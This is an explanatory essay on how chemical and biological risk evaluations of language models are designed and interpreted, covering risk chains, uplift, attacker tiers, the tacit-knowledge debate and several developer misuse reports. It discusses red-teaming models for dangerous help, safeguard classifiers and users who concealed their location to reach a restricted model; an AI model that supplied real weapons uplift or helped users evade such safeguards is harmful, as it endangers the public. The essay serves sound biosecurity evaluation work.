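# Threat models in chemical and biological evaluations of language models, and how they are used to interpret results

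## What these evaluations test, and why the feared outcome cannot be tested

A chemical or biological evaluation of a language model is a test of whether the model could help someone make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous bodies of text, scientific papers included, and so absorb a good deal of biology and chemistry that nobody set out to teach them. A vaccine researcher can use that knowledge, and so, perhaps, can a person planning mass harm. Such a person could already search the internet. But a website offers no help when something goes wrong halfway through an unfamiliar procedure, as Anthropic, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), pointed out, and a good enough model might. (Anthropic is the company that develops Claude.)

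Developers run most of these tests themselves before release. In a September 2026 document on its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes testing several "snapshots" of a model during training, then setting the risk level based on the version it intends to release. Some snapshots are "helpful-only", meaning they lack the training and filters that make a released model refuse dangerous requests. Testers want these versions because refusals would hide what the model can do. Government bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also test some models before release, by voluntary agreement with the developers. Outside specialists do much of the detailed work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, writes test questions, and staff of the consulting firm Deloitte have questioned models and graded plans that people wrote with the models'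 help.

Developers publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model and covers its capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models. Most of the tests in these documents are benchmarks, expert red-teaming or human uplift trials. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not.

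The trial comes closest to measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks leave out the person using the model, and that red-teamers tend to stop once harmful text appears, without checking what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Trials address both problems, but they take months, and developers skip them for some models. Even a perfect trial would not test the feared outcome directly, because the volunteers would be doing something other than building a weapon.

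### The experiment nobody can run

The decisive experiment would give the model to half of a large group of people who want to commit mass murder, then compare the number of attacks by each half. International law forbids the use of microorganisms and toxins as weapons through the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, both cited in *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond*. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of chemical weapons. A smaller experiment, in which trusted volunteers make a weapon and then destroy it, would still produce a weapon.

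Real attacks are too rare to substitute for a test. Swiss life scientists who discussed the subject for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) could point to one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic likewise describes past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists as rare, with limited casualties. If, for illustration, serious attacks happened once every twenty years on average and language models doubled that rate, the chance of a decade without an attack would be about 37 percent, compared with about 61 percent without the models. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether models had raised the risk, and no model stays current for nearly that long. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 within about ten weeks of each other.

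The most feared event would also be much larger than anything in that record, so nobody would choose to learn from it by letting it happen. To convey the scale of a pandemic, Anthropic's risk report cites estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19.

Developers can observe attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse as one of seven categories. Such cases are evidence that somebody intends misuse, but they are poor evidence about outcomes because the company intervened. They also can't be used to estimate how often people make such attempts, because the company selected the most notable cases to publish.

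Every evaluation has two parts, a measurement on a proxy (a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one) and an argument about what the result implies about the harm. Readers need both the scores and the argument to interpret the evaluation. The argument rests on a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, with what kind of weapon, through which steps, and where a language model would help.

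Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes strong results on the tests the company could run, but says they are hard to translate into help for a real attacker over a project lasting months. This is because the tests use proxies, the company does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people gain through experience and mentorship and that is hard to put into writing.

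Safety rules also shape the proxies, sometimes making them less like a real attack. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI had participants answer written research tasks covering five stages of an attack, but tied each task to a different biological agent and process so that nobody would come away with a complete, usable plan. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that no participant had to make the stages fit together, as a real attacker would. OpenAI also noted that the study tested access to information, not physical construction.

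Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check a proxy before relying on it. They would map tasks by similarity and accept a proxy only if scores on it predict scores on other safe tasks nearby with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. This would weed out bad proxies, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from the safe tasks to the forbidden one, and accounting for a quarter of the variation is a modest basis for doing so.

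### The risk chain

Most threat models in this field have the shape that Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, gave to the problem. They treat an attack as a risk chain, a sequence of stages that an attacker must complete one after another. In the outline that Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, take from them, a person forms a harmful intention, arrives at an idea, obtains the biological information that the idea requires, turns the information into physical material, tests the material, and releases it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. If the stages are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each one:

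P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Sandberg and Nelson assume that each of these chances rises with the actor's "power", roughly skill and resources, along an S-shaped curve, and that powerful actors are far rarer than weak ones. Under those assumptions, when the chain is long, the most likely perpetrator of an actual attack is a powerful actor, despite their rarity, because the chain filters out the weak ones. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When the stages differ in difficulty, success depends mostly on the hardest one.

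In a hypothetical attack with six stages, an attacker would pass five of them with 90 percent probability each and the sixth with 1 percent, so the overall chance of success is about 0.6 percent. A tool that makes one of the easy stages certain raises this to only 0.66 percent, while a tool that lifts the hard stage from 1 to 10 percent multiplies it by ten. An evaluator who measures help at an easy stage can therefore report an impressive result even when that help barely changes the overall chance of success.

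There is a catch, however. A language model is a general assistant and may help a little at every stage. With six stages at 50 percent each, overall success is about 1.6 percent; at 60 percent each it is about 4.7 percent, three times as high, though no single test would have found anything dramatic. The multiplication also leaves out second attempts, and an assistant that explains what went wrong is presumably worth most on the second attempt. The chain is a good way to organise an argument and a crude way to calculate. People use it mainly for the former: in January 2026 RAND, in the workshop behind *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, had small teams devise countermeasures for different parts of the chain. (RAND is an American policy research institute.)

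### Uplift, marginal risk, and the step from capability to risk

Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a language model, compared with the same person using other available tools. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of the person with the model) / (performance of the person without it)

so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If the person could do nothing at all unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio infinite, which they treat as a warning flag of its own. The ratio is easy to grasp but conceals the starting point. Going from 1 to 2 percent of a task and going from 45 to 90 percent both give U = 2, and only the second person is anywhere near finishing.

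Marginal risk applies the same comparison to harm. It is the risk that a model adds to what the internet, existing models and other tools already make possible. The estimate depends heavily on what the baseline includes. If every developer counts its rivals' models as already available, each can truthfully report that its own model adds little risk, even though the industry as a whole adds a lot. To address this, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assesses both the risk that the company's models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. It calls the second absolute risk.

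A capability is something a model can do. A risk is how likely some harm is and how bad it would be, which depends not only on capability but also on how many people want to cause the harm, what else stands in their way, and which requests the released product will fulfil. The same capability can therefore carry different risks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two products, released that November, that share an underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, so the risk from an anonymous member of the public differs between the two.

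One result shows how much argument is needed to get from a test score to a conclusion about the feared outcome. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of virology questions with images, many of which require working out why an experiment failed. Human experts scored 22.1 percent on questions within their own specialities. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent, according to the February 2026 risk report.

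A high score on this troubleshooting test is alarming only if three things are true, and the test measures none of them. First, troubleshooting has to be what stops attackers. If most would give up earlier because they lack materials or patience, better advice about failed experiments makes no difference. Second, novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, have to be able to use the answers, and there is some evidence to doubt this. Red-teamers working with Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward. Scores on expert-level questions are weak evidence of how well less knowledgeable users would do. Third, the attacker has to get through every other stage of the attack. Anthropic now reports the test only to track the trend, since all its models beat the experts.

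Evaluators also have to argue for a reassuring result, because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the testers prompted it badly. Several of the tests on Mythos 5.1 were prone to refusals, and for those Anthropic took some of its scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

### How the question moved, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 researchers were asking whether a chatbot added anything to a web search. An early study by Soice and colleagues that year had students without scientific training use chatbots to explore how an attack might go, but it had no comparison group with the internet alone. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Peppin and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024 and saw no immediate risk from the models of the day. OpenAI had already published its rules for more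 dangerous models in December 2023, which it has since said was well before any model came near such capabilities. Models came closer to them in 2025. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific training, and OpenAI, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, expected its own upcoming models to reach the level it calls "High".

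By 2026 the debate was about safeguards. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it launched the public version, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, as it describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In August RAND researchers proposed nine countermeasures, which covered biological datasets and design tools as well as AI companies, as Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Measurement has also become harder. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though a set of difficult ones still separates models. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. The commentator Zvi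 Mowshowitz agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and also wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

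## Specifying the threat: who, with what kind of weapon, helped in what way

Before choosing a test, an evaluator has to decide who the attacker is, what kind of weapon the attacker wants, and how the model would help, because these decisions determine which dangers the test could find. For example, a model may still be a great help to a student even if it teaches an experienced virologist nothing. A model that makes too many mistakes for a student to rely on may still save the virologist months of work, since the virologist catches the mistakes.

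### The attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts possible attackers into five tiers. GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI, published the report.

| Righetti's tier | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
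| Highly skilled individuals | One to five, with doctorates in a relevant field | Possibly a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates, plausibly with links to a state | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
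| Highly capable group | A world-class team, probably with links to a state | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

The tiers' budgets overlap, and past programmes show that spending does not reliably show whether an attacker is a state. By Righetti's figures, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, roughly twice what South Africa's government spent on biological weapons and not far short of Iraq's $80 million. The Soviet programme, at about $35 billion, would exceed even the top tier's budget. The tiers differ mostly in how many trained people the attacker can assemble.

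Righetti's analysis covers only the first two rows of the table, which describe "lone wolves" (up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation), and only weapons that could start an epidemic. It focuses on epidemics because they could kill more people than most other threats. It focuses on lone attackers because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances more than those of a state that already employs weapons scientists. There are also far more potential novices than experts. Righetti counts about 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and roughly 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology. Because the analysis leaves out stronger attackers, Righetti suggests treating its estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

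A lone attacker may be a trained scientist, although developers too have mostly worried about novices. One of Righetti's examples of a lone wolf is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, discusses two more trained people who tried to make biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, and al-Qaeda's was a microbiologist who specialised in food production. Sandbrink thinks a language model might have supplied some of what they lacked, but notes that Aum also failed for other reasons.

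These people had expert credentials but were beginners at much of what they were attempting. Neither a trial with undergraduates nor red-teaming by specialists in biological weapons would represent them. A threat model should therefore state how much experience the attacker has with the particular work, as well as their highest degree.

### Wider access or a higher ceiling

AI could help an attacker in two different ways, a distinction Righetti takes from Sandbrink. A language model mainly widens access by giving more people abilities that experts already have. It can combine scattered sources, explain things at a beginner's level, and bring up considerations that the user did not know to ask about. A biological design tool, which is a model trained on biological data that helps design proteins or other biological agents, mainly raises the ceiling on harm, since it could let skilled people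 do harm that nobody could do before. If people have both, more of them could cause this greater harm, and Sandbrink calls this interaction a crucial area to follow.

These two kinds of help call for different tests. To measure access, an evaluator compares people of modest skill with and without the model. The standard of success is clear because experts can already do the work. To measure the ceiling, the evaluator needs the best existing teams for comparison. Such people are few and expensive, and success is harder to judge because nobody has yet done the work.

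Sandbrink also describes an effect that neither test would detect. If AI makes laboratory work seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, and one of them may succeed even if the AI gave them little help.

AI design tools could make biological weapons more attractive to states by making the weapons more predictable. The Washington national security think tank CNAS (2024) judged states unlikely to carry out large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. History fits this judgement. According to Sandbrink, the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons either, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. All of these obstacles except the fear of retaliation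 are technical, so an evaluator who leaves states out of the threat model because of them has to keep checking what design tools can do.

### Language models that operate biological tools

In 2023 it was reasonable to assign wider access to language models and a higher ceiling to design tools. That division has become much less tidy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concerns AI agents, meaning language models that can plan, use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. (The Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models.)

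Biological tools are hard to use because the user has to pick the right one, prepare its inputs, write code to connect it to other tools, and interpret technical outputs, which takes training in both biology and computing. An agent can do some of this for the user. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could already handle the initial steps of selecting and operating several biological tools. The same agent might therefore help a novice use existing tools and help an expert combine them in ways that were impractical before. Sandbrink's distinction still holds, but it is now between two effects that a single system can have.

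If one evaluator tests the language model without tools and another tests the tools without the language model, both may miss what the two can do together. The Forum wants evaluations to cover autonomous tool use, long chains of work, and whether a model can rebuild or adapt tools whose makers restricted access. It largely sets aside biological tools for harmless classification or quality control.

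The Forum also lists AI agents themselves as threats, alongside expert and non-expert people. It worries that an agent may carry out parts of the work with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt. Uplift is an awkward measure for this case because the person may do very little.

### Known weapons and new ones

A threat model also has to specify whether the attacker wants a type of weapon that somebody has already made or a new one that could do more harm. This choice overlaps with the previous one, since wider access mostly means copying known weapons and a higher ceiling mostly means new ones. But an expert might use a model to make a known weapon faster, and a less skilled person might try to copy a worse pathogen once somebody has discovered it. The second possibility is why Righetti includes scenarios in which AI helps with discovery even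 though the attackers are lone individuals.

Known weapons are easier to test for than new ones, and the proxy problem is less severe for them. Experts know what a correct answer about a known weapon looks like, so they can write questions and grade replies. For a new design there is no answer key, and checking whether it works would mean making it. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that such checks could themselves cause an accident, and that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations to avoid this.

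Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the threat of new weapons. In their December 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues emphasised how hard it is to design a new disease and how far biological tools fell short even in legitimate use. Several studies had found that structures predicted by AlphaFold, the best-known protein model, worked less well for drug design than structures measured experimentally. A few months later, Pannu and colleagues listed examples of worrying capabilities, only one of which had been fully realised and validated.

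*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, takes the other side and warns against treating nature as the upper limit. It cites a 2006 report by the US National Academies, which argued that evolution favours pathogens that can coexist with their hosts, so known pathogens may give a misleading idea of what is possible. This argument is about what could exist, and it includes no estimate of when anyone could make such a pathogen. The evidence about the tools' weaknesses is now two years old, a long time for these tools. Neither side's evidence settles how likely a new weapon is today, so evaluators have a reason to test for it directly.

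### Why biology comes before chemistry

Developers and researchers usually put biological threats first because an infectious agent can spread by itself. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round and about a million in the twentieth. A chemical does not multiply, so the harm it can do depends on how much the attacker makes and releases. Sandbrink gives this as the reason biological risks may exceed chemical ones, and Pannu and colleagues describe non-transmissible pathogens and toxins as "self-limited".

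The important distinction is whether a weapon can start an epidemic, which does not exactly match the division between biological and chemical weapons. Toxins come from living things but do not spread from person to person, and some dangerous bacteria hardly do either. The 2001 anthrax letters were a biological attack, but Righetti excludes them from the analysis because they could not have started an epidemic. For setting priorities, they belong with chemical attacks.

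Giving biological threats priority over chemical ones depends partly on looking at the worst case. Someone who cared more about which attack is most likely might choose differently. Aum Shinrikyo's biological efforts failed, but in 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people with a chemical agent on the Tokyo subway. In 2026, some people with a background in chemistry argued that evaluators should treat chemical threats as a separate field. They were concerned that when biologists design most "chem-bio" tests, the tests focus on pathogens and leave out chemistry problems. They did not claim that a chemical attack could do as much harm as a pandemic.

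The argument is a good one, partly because chemicals do not multiply. That fact puts chemistry second, but it also means that a chemical attacker who wants mass casualties has to produce enough of the chemical, and scaling up production is a different problem from making a small quantity. People designing a test for infectious agents have little reason to include questions about scale. Asking a model about a fixed list of dangerous chemicals would not fill the gap, because knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from being able to plan, correct and scale up a process. Nor could any list cover the enormous number of possible compounds. Sandbrink himself opens with a chemical example, in which researchers showed that an AI tool for drug discovery could propose plausible new toxic chemicals.

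A chemical threat model might concern a large-scale attack or the poisoning of a few chosen people, for which scale hardly matters. An evaluator has to say which attack they mean, because a language model could be useful for one and nearly useless for the other.

### A sound threat model and a sound test

Peppin and colleagues argued that determining whether a model increases biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. They reviewed the literature on two threat models, one in which language models help with information and planning and one in which biological tools help create harmful agents. They found that the work on both was early, often speculative, and limited in its methods.

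Four studies of language models were available to review. The smallest involved about a dozen students or fewer, and the largest involved 100 people. RAND did not specify which models its 45 participants used. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants or the statistical significance. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on three of the four studies, so they were less independent than they looked.

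Their deeper objection was that the studies tested too little of the attack. Finding information is an early stage in the risk chain, and they knew of no empirical study that connected better information to later stages. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, design tests that resemble real conditions, and pay more attention to models built for biology.

Later work has partly addressed this with tests that go beyond finding information. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that language models outperformed virologists in the virologists' own areas on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Because it is a written test, it shows that a model can give good advice about laboratory work, but not whether a person could follow that advice.

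Researchers have also tried to connect capability to harm. Righetti built a model that starts with the number of potential attackers and ends with the number of deaths. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These studies supply the explicit link that Peppin and colleagues found missing, but they base it largely on expert judgement rather than the measurement Peppin and colleagues had asked for.

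The objection about independence has been less successful. Deloitte, which bought Gryphon Scientific in April 2024, has continued to test models for developers, though SecureBio and government institutes now do a good share of the work.

Their advice to concentrate on models built for biology seems partly right. They supported it with evidence that general models struggled to beat specialised ones, which is much less persuasive now that general models outscore virologists and can operate biological tools. But the specialised models had received very little scrutiny. Pannu and colleagues could find no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological sequences or structures. The usual written questions can't be used to test a model that works only with genetic sequences, so the developers of Evo 2, a large model of that kind, adapted an existing performance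 benchmark instead.

### Starting from the capability

Peppin and colleagues wanted more precise threat models, but Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to start with the capabilities that could lead to the worst outcomes and avoid building tests around particular pathogens or attack scenarios. In the 2024 version, they say it is not enough to ask whether a tool increases the risk of "bioweapons planning". The phrase is ambiguous, leaves too much out, and makes little sense for a model that does not produce plans.

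They object to lists of pathogens based on decades of experience with risky research. A list gives clear rules for controlling physical samples, but it can't include new designs, and modern biotechnology often works with parts of organisms rather than whole ones. They object to scenarios because they think nobody can predict exactly how a future terrorist or hostile state will misuse biology. They would start instead with any capability that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something transmissible that might cause a pandemic, or a similar event in animals or plants. Because they care about the outcome, they include accidents as well as attacks.

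This is good advice about what to test first. It keeps evaluators from preparing for the wrong pathogen and directs scarce effort to the largest harms. The authors accept that it neglects smaller, more common ones.

A list of capabilities cannot replace a threat model. If a test shows that a model has one of the listed capabilities at the level of a competent specialist, this could change a great deal for a small group with no specialists but changes little for a state with a hundred. To judge the risk, the evaluator still has to specify who would use the model and what they could already do. The two approaches work well enough together if the evaluator uses the list to choose the tests and an account of the attackers to interpret the results.

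### The scientists in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five real cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. The people behind all five were working scientists, not the novices that threat models usually focus on.

In one case, Anthropic's classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests, blocked a request for help with a funding application. The application described civilian researchers working on a virus, but the work would take place at a military institute. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a different virus. The classifier limited that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In the third case, someone had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an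 hour. The last two researchers studied toxins, largely for medical purposes, in state-supported programmes.

Anthropic did not claim to have discovered five weapons projects, though a reader could easily get that impression from CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). "We do not assert that they intended harm," Anthropic wrote of the scientists. It could see what they asked for and, in several cases, what kind of institution or programme the work belonged to, but not what the results were for. All the work had possible civilian uses, such as vaccines or painkillers.

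The researchers' secrecy is not conclusive either. They had hidden their locations, but people in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude have to do that to use it. One asked for deliberately vague descriptions in progress reports, which is more suspicious, although a scientist with confidential results might do the same. Even a sincere account from the scientists might be wrong about the purpose of their work. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. In both toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the users were in unsupported regions.

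Anthropic's cases show that trained people with institutional backing use language models for work that could contribute to weapons, and that some go to considerable trouble to get access. A threat model that contains only novices leaves these people out. The cases do not show that scientists are a more common threat than novices, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and a novice who openly asks for a weapon and is refused does not make a notable case. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would naturally find scientists because it covered research institutions.

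Anthropic's safeguards had the same gap. The company had designed its classifier to keep novices away from information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The classifier may have done this very well, but it was not designed to stop scientists working on something new. In the last three cases it let most or all of the work through, and Anthropic says this was by design in the case of the toxin research.

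Anthropic's focus on novices was reasonable when the company adopted it. Its tests of 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed that the models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. A threat model that was sound when adopted can therefore become outdated as models improve.

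An evaluation can be correct about the people it tested and still mislead a developer about others. Suppose a large, well-run trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 2 to 3 percent, but the same model lets a trained team finish a year's design work in four months. A developer who concluded from the trial that the model posed little risk would be wrong about the trained team, whom nobody had tested. A larger trial would only measure the effect on novices more precisely. Testing only experts can mislead just as easily, because the fact that they learned nothing new from a model doesn't show how much a novice would learn.

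Righetti's five tiers, combined with known and new weapons, biological and chemical ones, and models with and without specialised tools, give forty combinations. A serious trial of even one takes months, so no evaluator can test them all. Evaluators can sensibly leave out the many that are implausible or unimportant, but they should name the plausible ones they haven't tested, as Righetti does with the stronger attackers, so that readers don't mistake a reassuring result about one kind of attacker for a result about all of them.

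## Deciding which step holds attackers back

Help from a model matters most at the steps where attackers fail, so an evaluator needs a theory about what is stopping them now. Specialists were arguing about that well before chatbots existed.

### Five candidates

The simplest theory is that attackers lack information. As Righetti notes, published instructions can leave out details or scatter them across several papers, and a newcomer may get confused or stuck. Even experts disagree about which pathogens would cause an epidemic if released. If missing information is the barrier, language models are a serious problem, because supplying information is what they do best. Harvard's Belfer Center takes roughly this view of the near term. It considers the most immediate misuse risk to be lower barriers for inexperienced people, partly because models can stand in for know-how that used to take decades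 to acquire.

The main rival theory is that a lack of hands-on skill holds attackers back. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and then failing repeatedly. A student can need more than fifty attempts even to move small amounts of liquid accurately. If Olvera is right, a model that can reproduce every published procedure still gives a novice fairly little help.

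An attacker also has to plan the operation, obtain materials and work for months without anyone noticing. Someone skilled in the laboratory may be careless about this, and one mistake can end the attempt. Righetti rates this barrier "medium" and gives a rating of "hard" to both knowing what to make and making it. However, the evidence for the two "hard" ratings is limited, and experts agree more about the "medium" one.

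Organisation and resources matter most for groups. A group needs money, equipment and specialists in several fields, who have to trust each other enough to admit when something has gone wrong. All of this is hard to arrange in secret. A lone attacker has no colleagues to coordinate, but needs expertise in every field involved.

Finally, few people may want to use such weapons. Philip Egert makes this case in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of scholarly reviews. He asks why a terrorist group would spend years on a weapon that may never work when explosives are cheap and go off on a chosen day. Intent also depends on how hard the work looks. Egert quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

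No test of a model can measure people's intent to attack, but their ability to do so still matters even if a lack of intent is the main barrier. If one in ten million capable people would try, doubling the number of capable people doubles the expected number of attempts.

The rarity of attacks can't show which theory is right, because all five predict it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* argues that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if these weapons were simple to make. This is a fair argument against the view that they are simple to make, but attacks would be nearly as rare if few groups were interested in them. Cases in which people had the intent and the money and still failed are more informative.

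### The case for tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used those cases to make the best-known argument about tacit knowledge, first in a 2012 article and then in the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She interviewed former weapons scientists and studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo's. By her account, none got results that matched its investment. She argues that this is because a written procedure contains only part of what its author knows, while the rest passes between people who work side by side and fades when they stop practising.

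She returns to the example of the Soviet anthrax weapon in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which applies the argument to AI. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce it until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. The staff also had to adapt the process to their site by experiment. Production took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

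Bad organisation worsened the shortage of know-how. Soviet scientists sometimes faked results, Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists, and Aum lost know-how when it moved its work away from Tokyo for security reasons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the 2012 article that these problems hold back small programmes as much as large ones, and that secrecy makes them worse by limiting who can learn from whom.

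She doubts that a language model changes much of this, because its instructions, even when correct, are just more written information. People without training can't tell which instructions are correct. She also objects that most assessments stop at the first stage, making a biological agent, although an agent is not yet a weapon.

Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, agreed that people who assess the threat often neglect tacit knowledge, which distorts their assessments. But they also argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of the barrier, years before a beginner could show a chatbot a photograph of a failed experiment. An editorial in *Nature* (2014) contrasted their finding with nuclear weapons, where know-how was fading because nobody was testing the bombs, while in biology people were sharing more and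 more of it.

The reviewers in Eden and colleagues admired the book, but two of them raised problems that matter for evaluators. Jacques Hymans objected that it never defines success. Armies want weapons that they can aim and store, and that won't kill their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of this, so a programme could fail as a military project and still be extremely dangerous. Hymans's example is the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. The book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, years after the leak.

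Alexander Montgomery objected that the Soviet complex's failure to engineer new pathogens is a poor test of whether anyone could, because the complex had so many problems that Montgomery wondered how it had ever produced anything useful. The other cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. When a programme has too little skill, frightened staff and incompetent leaders all at once, we can't tell from its failure which of these was decisive.

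### The replies

The usual reply to the tacit-knowledge argument is that technology gradually removes the need for skill. The New Atlantis' *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* described this "de-skilling" argument and the tacit-knowledge argument as the two sides of the debate long before language models were good at biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that people have predicted de-skilling with every innovation since the 1980s. That is a reason to be cautious about the latest prediction, though a language model that answers questions helps in a different way than a better laboratory instrument does.

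SecureBio published a more specific reply in October 2026, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure or recognise common failures in weeks to months. They think only diagnosing novel failures takes years to learn. They add that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

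This argument is persuasive about how quickly people can learn basic skills, but less so about whether basic skills are enough. The paper's conclusion depends on its claim that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills, and the number of biology graduates is not evidence for or against that claim. Most of those graduates also had teachers, whereas an attacker working in secret may not.

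In the June 2025 version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey call it a mistake to assume that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. RAND published a later version that December as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use this case and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses to identify "elements of success" in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

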